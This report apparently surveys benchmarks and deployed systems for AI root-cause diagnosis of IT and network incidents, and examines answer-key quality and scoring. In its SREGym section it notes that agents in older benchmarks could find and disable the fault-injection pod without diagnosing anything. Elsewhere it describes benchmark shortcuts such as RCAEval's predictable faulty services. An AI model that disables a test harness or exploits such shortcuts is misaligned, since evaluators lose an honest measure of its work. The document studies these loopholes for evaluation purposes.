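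ITBench-AA has 59 tasks, 19 of them unpublished so that models can't have seen them in training. Each task is a recorded snapshot of a broken Kubernetes system, with its alerts, events, traces, metrics, logs and a map of how its parts connect. The agent explores the snapshot with shell commands for up to 100 turns and must submit the smallest set of independent root causes.

In one public task, users see errors from the frontend. The alerts show when the incident happened, and the traces and logs narrow it to the frontend's traffic. The correct answer is in the configuration files, where a network policy (a rule about which connections Kubernetes allows) blocks all of the frontend's ports.

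An answer that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of submitted causes that are true. In the example, submitting the policy alone scores 100%, the policy plus the frontend service scores 50%, and the frontend service alone scores zero. The published score is the average over three attempts at every task, so a score of 50% does not mean that a model solved half of the incidents.

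When ITBench-AA came out, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Six months later, in late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first at 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%, so the top score had risen nine points.

Longer investigations did not produce better answers. In the results that Artificial Analysis and IBM posted on Hugging Face in May, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that kept searching tended to add symptoms, or parts of the tool that had injected the fault, to a correct answer. The scoring counts naming the tool's controller as a mistake, although in a sense that program did cause the incident.

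ITBench-AA starts from alerts, which is much easier than starting from a vague complaint because the alerts already show when the trouble happened and roughly where. Its top score is about twice the best medium-difficulty score on ORCA-Bench, but the comparison is loose because the two benchmarks use different scoring rules.

### Tests on a running system

An engineer can also investigate a live system in ways that recorded files don't allow, such as sending a test request or watching whether an error persists. *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) is an early test that gives the agent a live system. It starts a small application, such as a social network or a hotel booking service, generates artificial traffic and injects a fault. An intermediary program passes the agent's commands to the system and returns the output. Chen, Shetty and colleagues had considered replaying past incidents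 from companies' records, but the data is proprietary and the systems vary too much.

AIOpsLab splits the work into detecting a fault, locating it, identifying its cause and repairing it. In Chen, Shetty and colleagues (2025), the best agent, Flash, succeeded on 59.32% of the tasks, while GPT-4 with shell access succeeded on 49.15% and GPT-3.5 on 15.25%. These percentages combine all four kinds of task, and the models are now several generations old.

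Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built *SREGym* as a successor to AIOpsLab and ITBench. They object that the older tests mostly inject one application fault into an otherwise quiet system. SREGym also hides the program that injects the fault, which in both older tests runs as an identifiable pod that an agent can find and disable without diagnosing anything.

SREGym has 90 problems, of which 34 come from the older tests, 43 are similar but use other applications and components, and 13 involve new kinds of failure. While the agent works, the framework injects background noise in the form of brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a pod that crashes and restarts. Two kinds of disturbance occur every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes.

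The agent writes its diagnosis in plain language. A language model then grades it against nine yes-or-no questions about whether the agent found the right component, described the fault correctly and judged its extent correctly. A diagnosis needs about seven yeses to pass. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95% of a sample of 100 diagnoses.

| Agent and model | All 90 problems, no noise | All 90 problems, noise | 34 older problems, no noise | 13 new kinds, no noise |
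|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 74.5% | 38.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 76.5% | 25.6% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 70.6% | 33.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 42.2% | 15.4% |

The percentages are the share of correct diagnoses. Stratus is an agent built for handling incidents. Stronger models have come out since, so current scores are probably higher. Noise lowered the scores of the three better pairs by about ten points each. According to Clark and colleagues, all the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for, and that anomaly was sometimes noise. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating. On the 13 new kinds of failure alone, three of the four pairs did slightly or clearly better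 with noise, but 13 problems are too few to support a conclusion.

Some of the new failures have overlapping causes. In one, a program is configured to give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a short burst of processor load makes all the calls time out together, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the burst ends. The agents reliably found the configuration or another single contributing cause, but none identified both interacting causes. Another problem had a single fault, a node's disk that returned occasional read errors. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run and never proposed checking the disk.

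Fu and colleagues' own benchmark also uses running systems, with 20 tasks, but it grades only the repair.

### ClickHouse's trial in August 2025

A smaller experiment gives a closer look at what a vague prompt does. Palacin and Brown (2025), in *Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?*, worked at ClickHouse, a database company, and gave models access to telemetry from the OpenTelemetry shop. The opening prompt said that users had reported issues with the application and asked for the cause. If the answer was wrong, the researchers added hints. They used four faults:

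- Payments failed for customers with gold loyalty status.
- A growing cache slowed the recommendation service.
- One product failed to load.
- A payment cache filled up and rejected new entries.

Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 solved both payment faults from the opening prompt but needed hints for the other two. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at first missed the gold-status fault. GPT-4.1 reported slow responses in several services, and Gemini blamed a connection that is meant to stay open for a long time. Both found the fault after the researchers told them that the complaints concerned payments.

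Even that hint didn't help Gemini with the full payment cache. It found that a switch called cartFailure was off and advised turning it on, which would have caused a second failure. Gemini did solve the product fault by itself in about a minute, but in that case it could read in an error message that a failure switch was on. OpenAI released GPT-5 as the researchers were finishing, and they found that it performed about as well as o3.

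Palacin and Brown concluded that models were not ready to diagnose incidents alone and that engineers need a fast database, which ClickHouse sells. They acknowledged that the faults were fairly easy, the data contained few unrelated problems and the prompt was deliberately naive. The trial covered four faults and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current systems. In July 2026 ClickHouse's Brown was still citing it as evidence that engineers should stay involved.

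Engineers are not always right either. InfoQ's *Report Finds LLMs Not Yet Ready to Replace SREs in Incident Management* describes Tomasz Szandała's test of engineers and older models, including GPT-4o, on eight failures in a controlled online shop. The models scored 44–58% and the engineers 62%. With better prompts the models reached 60–74%, while the engineers scored over 80%. A score for engineers on the same tasks would make ORCA-Bench's 25.3% easier to interpret.

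Newer models do well when software has already narrowed the evidence. Sivko (2026), in *The hard part of AI root cause analysis is no longer the model*, gave 11 models the same prompt of about 9,800 tokens. Software from Coroot, the monitoring company that published the test, prepared the prompt from the telemetry of one incident, in which a fault-injection tool was delaying traffic between a catalog service and its database.

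The database's records made the database look like the cause. Postgres, the database program, times a query until it has sent the last byte of the reply, so a slow network makes the query appear slow. Ten of the 11 models still identified the experiment, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The other, Qwen3 Coder Next, blamed the database and suggested giving it more capacity.

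Sivko concludes that reasoning over good evidence is largely solved and that the hard part is preparing the evidence. That conclusion rests on only one incident, and the incident was easier to diagnose than a real network fault because a Kubernetes event in the prompt recorded the start of the experiment. A real fault leaves no such entry. Still, the result fits the findings of ORCA-Bench, where agents did worst when they had to work out for themselves where to look.

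### Is performance in companies lower still?

In its account of Gong and colleagues' results, Traversal argues that ORCA-Bench probably overestimates how well models would do inside a company, because the shop's code is public, agents handle one incident at a time, and they start without the organisation's accumulated knowledge. Real systems are also larger, change all the time and produce much more telemetry.

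Some of these reasons are convincing. Nineteen services are few next to the hundreds or thousands in a production system, and a larger system has more unrelated anomalies at any moment. Clark and colleagues' agents scored ten points lower with a little background noise, which suggests that these anomalies matter. A model may also do better on public code that it saw in training, so Fu and colleagues inject new faults into their public applications and block the agents from code-hosting sites.

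The agent's lack of accumulated knowledge, however, makes the benchmark harder, and a company could supply that knowledge. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes how an engineer who has seen a type of fault before recognises its symptoms and checks the likely cause directly, while a newcomer would need to investigate. It also cites Google's estimate that a good playbook, a written guide to known problems, makes repairs about three times faster. Current agents usually discard what they learned once an incident is over.

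Such knowledge is valuable because incidents repeat. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that 36.2% of incidents with a recorded troubleshooting guide occur at least twice. As a rough illustration with partly invented numbers, suppose that 36% of a company's incidents are repeats, and that the size of its system lowers an agent's accuracy on new incidents from the benchmark's 25.3% to 15%. New incidents then contribute 9.6 points to overall accuracy (64% of 15%), so the agent would need to get only about 44% of the repeats right to match the benchmark.

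Companies also differ in how often an incident starts with a vague complaint. One with good alerts will seldom have to start from "site issues", so the 10% score is a poor guide to how an agent would do on its usual incidents. Traversal's inference is therefore reasonable for an agent with only telemetry access to a large, unfamiliar system, but it doesn't follow for one that also has the company's incident history and precise alerts.

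Giving a model past cases may not be enough, though. They helped considerably in Huang and colleagues' tests, but in *Cloud-OpsBench* the same examples made some models better and others worse.

*Diviner* (2026), which describes a diagnostic agent for large-scale infrastructure, offers a possible reason. A full postmortem contains irrelevant details and conclusions that engineers reached only afterwards, and it can bias the agent towards the cause of the earlier incident. Diviner therefore reduces each reviewed incident to a short record of its scope, symptoms, relevant change, mechanism, distinguishing evidence and mitigation. In a new incident, the agent uses similar records to choose what to check, but it still has to confirm the cause from current evidence.

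## How far can the answer keys be trusted?

Every accuracy figure for a diagnostic tool comes from comparing its answers with an answer key. Most keys come from researchers who break a test system and record what they broke, competition organisers who do the same for their contestants, or company engineers who investigate a real incident and write down what they concluded. Any of them can get an entry wrong. Even a correct entry is useless for scoring if the telemetry the tool receives shows no sign of the fault.

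### Where the labels come from

Researchers who inject a fault into a system know what they broke, so they can label it accurately. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) copy each label directly from the injection tool's settings, such as the type of fault and the service it hit. But a correctly labeled fault may not have caused an incident, because a large system absorbs many faults without any user noticing.

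Fang and colleagues injected 9,152 faults into a 50-service version of the TrainTicket application and kept a case only if requests at the system's entry points failed more often or became slower. Of these, 1,430 (16%) passed. Older test sets had no such check. The researchers examined 737 cases from eleven of them and found that in 18%, no service showed a pronounced symptom, defined by a threshold such as twice the normal level of errors. In those cases, the answer key lists a root cause for a fault that had little measurable effect. But the measure is crude because it counts error lines and ignores their content, so a model that reads the logs might find some of these faults easily.

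An answer key can also omit faults. Fang and colleagues excluded GAIA, a set of more than a thousand cases, from their comparison because its logs show many injected faults but its key lists only a few of them. A tool that finds an unlisted fault is marked wrong. Riddell and colleagues took 152 cases from GAIA, one of their two datasets, though the problem may not affect those cases.

Competition labels have the same weaknesses. Bi and colleagues took six of their 90 cases from a 2022 contest in which the organisers injected faults into an online shop. The best method solved 53% of these, the lowest score among their eight sources, and the researchers attributed the failures on three of the cases to the data. In one, no metric on the faulty node clearly changed. In another, the fault left almost no trace in the data, and in the third, a different node had a burst of activity that isn't in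 the answer key.

Scores also depend on whether a dataset's makers label the service, the pod or the node as the root cause. Bi and colleagues accept a pod as the answer when the label is its service, but if the label is a payment pod, naming the payment service scores nothing, even though an engineer would find that answer helpful.

Real incidents have no record of an injected fault, so a company that tests a tool on its own past incidents relies on its engineers' reviews. The reviewers already know how each incident ended, which makes the clues that led to it look more obvious than they were. Cook, a physician, describes this hindsight bias in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on accidents. John Allspaw adds in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, a post on Kitchen Soap, his blog about running large websites, that people under stress often misremember what they saw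 and when. Reviews also tend to oversimplify, because managers want a quick answer, the engineers who built the failed part want the discussion to end, and some failures are too complicated for anyone to hold in their head.

### Is there one root cause to find?

Cook's main objection to naming a single root cause is that a serious accident needs several small failures at once, each necessary and none sufficient by itself. Complex systems have layers of defence, such as backups and trained staff, and a single failure rarely gets through them all. Small flaws are always present, because removing them all would cost too much and it is hard to see beforehand which ones matter. Cook concludes that it is wrong to pick one of them afterwards and call it the root cause, and attributes the habit to a social need to blame something specific.

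Cook was writing about patient safety, but Allspaw recommended the treatise to everyone who runs web infrastructure. In that commentary, Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail*, Allspaw guessed that they might find this point controversial. Allspaw's own version of it is that "there is no root cause".

Clark and colleagues' retry problem fits the argument well. A short burst of processor load set off retries that kept the system overloaded, but neither the burst nor the poor retry setting would have caused noticeable trouble alone.

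One of Allspaw's readers pointed out that a failure can have more than one cause even if a single action would have prevented it. The reader was answering an argument they reported hearing from engineers in most discussions of the subject, that whatever would have prevented the failure is its root cause. The reader's logic is right, but an on-call engineer still has to find something to change now that will bring the service back. In the inventory incident, that is the Service that selects no pods, and the question of why nobody noticed that its address had no pods behind it can wait for the review. In the retry problem, it is the retry setting, because the burst that started the trouble is already over.

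Cook's objection still leaves reason to search for a repairable fault, but it weakens the idea that each incident has exactly one correct answer. A single entry in the key is reasonable for an injected fault, because one known change separates the healthy system from the broken one. For a real incident, the entry records somebody's choice among several necessary conditions, and a tool that names another of them is marked wrong.

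### What the audits found

Bi and colleagues did the largest check of published answer keys. They examined 542 of the 2,359 cases released by eight sources. Under their screening rules, 194 of the 542 (36%) were unfit for a test.

| Reason for exclusion | Cases |
|---|---|
| The period before the fault was not clean, or another fault was close by | 69 |
| No evidence of the fault in the telemetry | 56 |
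| Incomplete data | 38 |
| Less than a third of the time window remained after the fault began | 37 |
| Several faults in a case that should have one | 20 |
| The faulty component, or its data, was missing | 14 |
| Contradictory labels | 8 |
| Failure of a preliminary check on cases with several faults | 5 |

The counts add up to 247 because a case could break more than one rule. Most of these violations don't mean that the label was false. For example, if the system was already disturbed before the fault, the label may be correct, but a tool that compares the periods before and during the fault has no sound baseline. Four kinds of violation cast doubt on the answer key itself: no evidence, several faults, a missing component and contradictory labels. They account for at most 98 cases, or 18% of those screened, and fewer if they overlap. The rate may also differ in the 1,817 unscreened cases.

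The screening may have passed some cases that nobody could solve from scratch. For most sources, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5.5) reviewed the label alongside the results of automatic checks and the twelve metrics that had changed the most. A case failed for lack of evidence only if neither the model nor the automatic check found any. A reviewer who already knows the answer finds supporting evidence much more easily than an investigator who starts from an alert. The screening may also have removed faults that people could see and the model couldn't, which would make the remaining test slightly easier for models.

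Traversal, the company behind ORCA-Bench, looked closely at OpenRCA, the test with 335 recorded failures. In Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, it describes three cases from the bank system in which the telemetry does not lead to the labelled answer:

- The key blames high memory use on a database server, starting at 14:57. Memory use on that server was about 98% before, during and after that time.
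- The key blames a full disk on a web server. Thirteen components showed anomalies, many of them more than this server did, and the server does not appear in the traces at all.
- The key blames processor load on one of two similar components. The two behaved almost identically, and the blamed one actually became faster during the incident.

In the first case, the reading never changes, so an OpenRCA question that asks for the start time has no answer. A model could still name the right server by noticing that 98% is high, and would earn credit for an observation that was equally true the day before.

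Traversal sells a competing approach to diagnosis, and three chosen examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The data is public, so anyone can run the same kind of check.

Gopal and Krishnan tried to sort such cases systematically. When their system failed on an OpenRCA case, they gave a model the correct answer, the system's reasoning and the underlying data, and asked it to build a chain of evidence to that answer. They recorded a reasoning gap if the evidence existed and data ambiguity if no source contained it. Two site reliability engineers agreed with the classifications. Gopal and Krishnan note that their count of ambiguous cases is a lower bound, because a model that knows the answer can build a chain to it even when the evidence alone would not identify that answer. Traversal's second example could easily be missed this way, since someone told to look for a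 disk problem on that web server might well find one and would have no reason to check the other twelve components.

### High scores without much diagnosis

Even with a correct answer key, a test can be poor if something other than diagnosis leads to the right answer. To check for this, Fang and colleagues wrote a deliberately naive method, SimpleRCA. It raises an alert when a metric passes a threshold, when a service becomes several times slower than normal, or when a service's logs contain too many words like ERROR. It then blames the service with the most alerts. The researchers compared how often its first answer was correct with published figures for specialised methods, none of which were language models.

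| Test set | Published method | SimpleRCA |
|---|---|---|
| RCAEval RE3, Sock Shop | 0% | 83% |
| RCAEval RE3, TrainTicket | 50% | 83% |
| Nezha, TrainTicket | 87% | 93% |
| AIOps 2021 | 72% | 63% |
| Eadro, TrainTicket | 99% | 81% |

SimpleRCA did best on seven of the eleven sets. Fang and colleagues attribute the Eadro method's lead to overlap between its training and test cases. SimpleRCA does so well because in 68% of the cases they examined, the injected service was the only one with a pronounced symptom, so counting alerts is enough to find it. That would fail in the inventory incident, where the broken service raised no errors.

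A language model's high score on such a set may therefore only mean that the model, too, picked the noisiest service. Two results suggest that current models do more than that. On Bi and colleagues' screened cases, Codex scored 77%, compared with 33% for their own version of SimpleRCA. On the harder TrainTicket set that Fang and colleagues built, eleven specialised methods averaged 21%, and the best scored 37%. *Beyond Fault Localization* reports 90% for an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 500 cases from the same set.

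In *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?*, Buljić (2026) found a different shortcut in RCAEval. The benchmark's oldest part, RE1, has 375 cases from three systems, in which 12, 23 and 70 services produce telemetry. Faults were injected into only five services in each system. Buljić wrote a ranker that reads no telemetry and lists the services that were at fault in the training cases. The faulty service was in its top five in 99.7% of the test cases.

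RCAEval's usual headline measure makes this worse. It averages the shares of cases in which the culprit is ranked first, in the top two, and so on up to the top five. By that measure, the blind ranker scored 48.8%, a random order 13.7%, and the best trained model in the main comparison 86.7%. Buljić argues that the trained model's lead should be measured from 48.8%, which roughly halves it.

When Buljić tested on a system absent from the training data, the blind ranker fell to 19.2% because the service names no longer matched. Two trained models lost 19 and 25 points, while a simple rule that picks the service with the largest deviation lost nothing. The trained models may therefore have partly learned which services this benchmark breaks, though Buljić presents this as a hypothesis, and three systems are too few to settle it.

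A language model that has never seen RCAEval doesn't know the five names, so it mostly can't use the shortcut. But the data is public, so a model may have seen it in training. A harness that learns from labelled incidents, such as Huang and colleagues' OpsHarness, could also pick up the names from RCAEval as a useful "rule". The possible gain is smaller for first-answer accuracy, since a guess among five services is right 20% of the time, as Bi and colleagues note. RCAEval seems easy for models. It supplies 27 of Bi and colleagues' 90 cases, and Codex solved 90% of those compared with about 72% of the rest.

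Buljić also found a source of error separate from the labels. RE1's column names differ between systems, so a program that looks for only one set of names finds nothing in 250 of the 375 cases. It fills the gaps with zeros and still produces a score. Buljić recorded 62 such defects during the study, and about half of them gave plausible-looking numbers.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that 15% of the labels in a test are wrong, and that a model's answer never matches a wrong label by luck. A model that is right 80% of the time would then have a measured accuracy of 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%, because it can score only on cases with correct labels. A perfect model would score 85%. The 15% is an invented figure, but correct labels that can't be inferred from the telemetry have the same effect as wrong ones, so Bi and colleagues' screening suggests that 15% could be realistic.

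Reversing the calculation gives a tool's real accuracy from its measured accuracy. If a tool scores 68% and between 5% and 20% of the labels are bad, its real accuracy is between 72% (0.68 ÷ 0.95) and 85% (0.68 ÷ 0.80), a wide range for someone deciding whether to trust it during an incident.

Errors in the answer key can change the ranking of the models if they resemble the errors that models make. The ranking would stay the same if they lowered every score by the same factor. In an invented test of 100 incidents, for example, 15 have a wrong label that blames the noisiest service instead of the broken one.

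| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 85 incidents with correct labels | 68 | 68 |
| Right on the 15 incidents with wrong labels | 12 | 3 |
| Gives the same wrong answer as the key | 0 | 12 |
| Real accuracy | 80% | 71% |
| Measured accuracy | 68% | 80% |

Model B scores 12 points higher because it makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the answer key. This problem is most likely with labels from hurried reviews, since a tired engineer and a language model may well both mistake the same obvious symptom for the cause.

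### Grading a written diagnosis

When the answer is a paragraph instead of a name, someone also has to decide whether the paragraph matches the key. The cheapest method counts the words that the two texts share. Take the reference "The inventory Service selected no pods, so cart lost contact" and two candidate answers:

- "The cart Service selected no pods, so inventory lost contact" uses exactly the same ten words and blames the wrong service.
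- "Nothing was running behind stock's fixed address" is correct and shares no words with the reference.

Word overlap gives full marks to the wrong answer and none to the right one. Similarity of meaning is a better measure. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and compares the lists. The right answer should do better this way. But the wrong one would probably still score high, because it describes the same sort of failure in the same system and differs only in which service is which, the detail an engineer needs. Riddell and colleagues' objection to such scores is strongest when the fault has passed through several services.

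Engineers can grade the answers themselves, and they will notice that cart and inventory are swapped. However, their time is expensive, and their grades depend heavily on the question they are asked. Riddell and colleagues complain that studies often ask for a general impression, such as how useful or correct a diagnosis seems, which reveals little about what was wrong with it.

The fourth method uses another language model as the judge. Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 search the recorded reasoning of six other models for 16 kinds of mistake, such as inventing evidence or blaming a component that only detected the symptom. They chose a judge from outside the tested models because models tend to rate their own answers more highly. They developed the list of mistakes over seven rounds. In each round, a person and GPT-5 separately marked the same 20 outputs, and the researchers then revised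 the definitions. After the final round, GPT-5 graded 3,073 records, far more than the researchers could have read as carefully.

A judge of this kind works best with narrow questions, like the nine yes-or-no questions that Clark and colleagues used. A fluent wrong answer is much less likely to pass "Does the answer blame the inventory Service?" than "Is this a good diagnosis?" But a judge can only be as good as its reference, so if the key wrongly names cart as the cause, the judge will favor answers that name cart.

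### What 97% agreement is worth

Researchers usually defend a key or a judge by reporting how often two graders agreed. The plain percentage can mislead, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give, and divides by the largest improvement over chance that was possible:

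kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

The researchers behind *Beyond Fault Localization* needed a key for the path each fault took through the system, which their test set lacked (OpenRCA 2.0 has such labels). One person drafted the paths for 500 cases with the help of a program. Two reviewers then accepted or rejected each draft independently, and a senior researcher settled the disagreements. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the drafts. One accepted 96.8% of them and the other 96.6%, which together give these counts:

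| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 477 | 7 |
| First reviewer rejects | 6 | 10 |

If the reviewers had accepted drafts at random at their rates of 96.8% and 96.6%, both would have accepted 0.968 × 0.966, or 93.5%, and both would have rejected 0.032 × 0.034, or 0.1%. Chance agreement is therefore 93.6%, and kappa is (97.4 − 93.6) ÷ (100 − 93.6), or 0.59. If each reviewer had accepted only half of the drafts, the same 97.4% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.95.

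The table shows that the reviewers agreed that most drafts were fine, but agreed much less often about which ones were bad. At least one reviewer objected to 23 drafts, and both objected to only ten of those. The key may still be good, since few drafts drew any objection. But the agreement figure is weaker evidence that the reviewers would have caught a wrong draft, especially since each of them started from a finished draft and only had to approve it.

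Riddell and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for their judge's reliability, based on two authors' review of 30 records it had graded. That is much higher than the kappa for the 500 paths, but 30 records is a small sample. If each record had involved one yes-or-no decision, with both answers equally common, one disagreement would give a kappa of 0.93 and two would give 0.87. The higher kappa also doesn't show that Riddell and colleagues' labels are better than the 500 paths, because one pair of graders approved drafts and the other applied a list of mistakes. Nor does a high kappa rule out shared errors, since two engineers who read the same mistaken review can agree and both be wrong.

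### Scoring a tool on a company's own incidents

A team that wants to know how well a tool works on its own systems can avoid many of these problems, but doing so will take some of its engineers' time.

1. Choose incidents that happened after the model's training data ends, and keep their reviews out of any store of past incidents that the tool can search. Save the telemetry as it stood when the alert arrived, without the later chat messages or the code change that fixed the problem. Bi and colleagues delete all traces of the injection tools from their cases for the same reason.

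2. Have two engineers label each incident separately, from the telemetry, before either has seen the tool's answer or the other's label. Ideally neither of them handled the incident. A third engineer settles the disagreements, and the team keeps a record of how many there were. With dozens of possible components, chance agreement is usually small, so the plain percentage and kappa will be close.

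3. Accept several causes. The engineers list every condition whose removal would have prevented the incident, and mark the one that had to change to restore service. The tool's score on the marked cause shows whether it helps the on-call engineer, and its score on the full list shows whether it might help with the review.

4. Attach evidence to every accepted cause, such as a log line or a query that another engineer can run. It has to distinguish that cause from the other suspects, so a disk alarm on one server is not enough if twelve other components look just as bad.

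5. Label an incident "undetermined" if no such evidence exists. On these incidents the tool should get credit for saying that it can't tell. Ordinary scoring gives nothing for that answer, which encourages guessing. A few quiet periods with no incident at all, like the controls in ORCA-Bench, test the same restraint.

6. Score two cheap rivals on the same incidents. One always blames the service that has failed most often in the past, and the other blames the service with the most alerts. If the tool barely beats them, the incidents are too easy or the tool isn't adding much.

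7. Run the tool at least three times on each incident, because its answers can change between runs, and report how often it was right every time as well as the average.

8. Report a range. Suppose the team has 60 incidents, of which the engineers label ten undetermined, and the tool is right on 35 of the other 50. That is 70%, but with so few cases the usual 95% range runs from about 56% to 81%. If the engineers suspect that a tenth of their labels are still wrong, the 70% itself could stand for a real accuracy of up to 78%, provided that the tool didn't match any of the wrong labels.

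## How well do models diagnose faults in computer networks?

Alibaba Cloud tested BiAn, a language-model tool, on 357 incidents from its own network. Its engineers had already agreed on which device failed in each incident, and BiAn ranked that device first in 95.5% of them. Bi and colleagues' best run on cloud services reached 88.9%, but the two tasks differ in several ways.

A computer network consists of devices, mostly routers and switches, joined by links. Each device passes packets (small pieces of data) towards their destination, and routers learn where to send them by exchanging routes with their neighbours through a protocol such as BGP. The root cause is usually a device, a port, a link or a setting, rather than a service. Most devices keep no record of each packet's journey, so engineers have little that resembles a trace. They instead read alarms, device logs, traffic counters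 and configurations, and send probes such as a ping, a small message that asks another device to reply.

One fault can raise alarms on many devices. When a router fails, each neighbour reports a lost link, and routers further away may report missing routes or falling traffic. At Alibaba, a single incident can set off alerts on anywhere from a few devices to hundreds, and the alert data averages 26.4 MB. Spare paths can instead hide a fault, because traffic flows around it.

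### How BiAn ranks suspects

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks*, describe BiAn after ten months of use. In a typical week, Alibaba's software repairs 2,377 anomalies automatically and leaves 202 to the on-call engineers. BiAn helps with those:

1. The monitoring system picks six suspects, mainly by the number of alerts. The failed device is among them in over 98% of incidents.
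2. Small language models summarise each suspect's alerts from 11 monitoring tools.
3. Others check the summaries for seven kinds of trouble, such as congestion, a recent change, or flapping (a link that keeps going down and coming back).
4. A larger model compares the suspects and gives each a score, and the scores add up to 1. It relies on a rule of thumb from Alibaba's engineers, that the failed device usually has more anomalies, and worse ones, than its neighbours.
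5. If one suspect clearly leads, BiAn stops. Otherwise it drops the least likely suspects and scores the rest three more times, adding a map of how they connect and a timeline of their alerts.

BiAn then averages each device's rank over the three runs, rather than its score, because a single odd run can distort an average score. Suppose devices X and Y score 0.6 and 0.3 in the first run, 0.5 and 0.4 in the second, and 0.2 and 0.7 in the third. Y has the higher average score (0.47 against 0.43), but X has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67) because it ranked first in two runs.

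In one real incident, three devices had similar scores. BiAn ranked one of them first because the timeline showed that device had raised its alerts earlier, and the engineers confirmed the choice within 1.5 minutes.

### Accuracy and time saved

Alibaba compared BiAn with a tool it already used, which blames the device with the most alerts.

| | BiAn | Most alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Failed device ranked first | 95.5% | 86.3% |
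| Failed device in the first two | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Failed device in the first three | 99.3% | 93.0% |
| Ranked first, when several devices tie for most alerts | 97.1% | 70.5% |

BiAn's first answer was right in 95.5% of cases, compared with 86.3% for counting alerts. Having a model read the alerts contributed little by itself, since BiAn's first round of scoring was right in 87.2% of cases. Re-examining a shorter list of suspects raised that to about 93%, and the network map and timeline accounted for the rest of the gain.

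The choice of model mattered less. BiAn scored between 93.2% and 95.7% with five models, which leaves newer models little room to improve on these cases. All five are now at least two generations old. Each diagnosis takes under 30 seconds and costs about $0.18.

The test favours BiAn in some respects. It includes only incidents for which the engineers could confirm a failed device. Alibaba was also developing BiAn during part of the 17 months the incidents come from, so the design may fit them better than future ones. BiAn assumes that exactly one device is at fault, doesn't yet handle link faults, and can't detect a fault that raises no alerts. Its accuracy fell below 90% on high-risk incidents, because many things were going wrong at the same time.

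To measure how much time BiAn saved, Alibaba added two shadow roles alongside the on-call engineers. One shadow engineer used BiAn, and the other used a version of RCACopilot, an earlier tool that names only the category of the cause. Engineers with BiAn found the failed device 20.5% faster on average than engineers working unaided, and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents. Alibaba tried to match the engineers' experience, but the comparison is still somewhat noisy because different people did the work.

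This compares the speed of engineers with and without BiAn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report how often an unaided engineer's first suspect was right, so the 95.5% can't be compared with human accuracy.

### When the noisiest device is innocent

Alibaba's alert-counting tool missed the failed device in every incident that took engineers more than five minutes to diagnose. A device that raises few or no alerts can still be at fault. For example, *SADE* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test fault in which a router's filter rule drops all traffic on TCP port 179, which BGP uses to exchange routes.

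In an invented example, router A can reach 40 customer networks only through router B, and someone adds this rule to B. The two routers stop receiving each other's BGP messages, and each soon declares the session lost. A then deletes the routes it had learned from B. With no route to the 40 networks, it drops traffic to them and raises an alarm for each one. B has a fixed route back to A, so it drops nothing and reports only the lost session and a fall in incoming traffic.

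| Check | Router A | Router B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 41 | 2 |
| BGP session | Lost at 10:04 | Lost at 10:04 |
| Ping to the other router | Works | Works |
| Filter rules | Nothing on port 179 | Drops port 179 |

Counting alarms wrongly points to router A, a kind of mistake called salience bias. The session's end time doesn't help, because both routers lost the session at the same time. The pings rule out a dead router or a broken cable, but both routers look healthy in this test because the filter lets pings through. Only the filter rules show which router is at fault.

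In the original test, the network had spare paths, so all 70 pings succeeded and the fault was even harder to see. Tseng and colleagues' agent found it by listing the filter rules on every device. BiAn reads alerts and doesn't run such checks, but its data includes recent commands and configuration changes, which could reveal the rule if someone had just added it.

### Optical links at Baidu

*First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower problem, faults in optical links. It describes OptiMIND, a deployed system that monitors several million optical transceivers in the data centres of the Chinese company Baidu. These devices turn electrical signals into light and back. Fixed rules and a prediction program first select the links most likely to fail. Language-model agents then assess the risk, locate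 the fault, diagnose its cause and suggest a repair. All the agents use one small model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained further on about 1,000 past faults. People review critical operations.

OptiMIND predicted failures with an F1 score of 97.7% over ten weeks of live data. F1 combines the share of predicted failures that were real with the share of real failures that OptiMIND predicted, so it doesn't measure how well the system diagnosed their causes. For diagnosis, Su and colleagues report only that OptiMIND's accuracy surpassed that of DeepSeek V3.2, a general model, by 47.6%. If DeepSeek was right 40% of the time, for example, OptiMIND would have been right 59% of the time if the gain is relative, and 88% if it is in percentage points.

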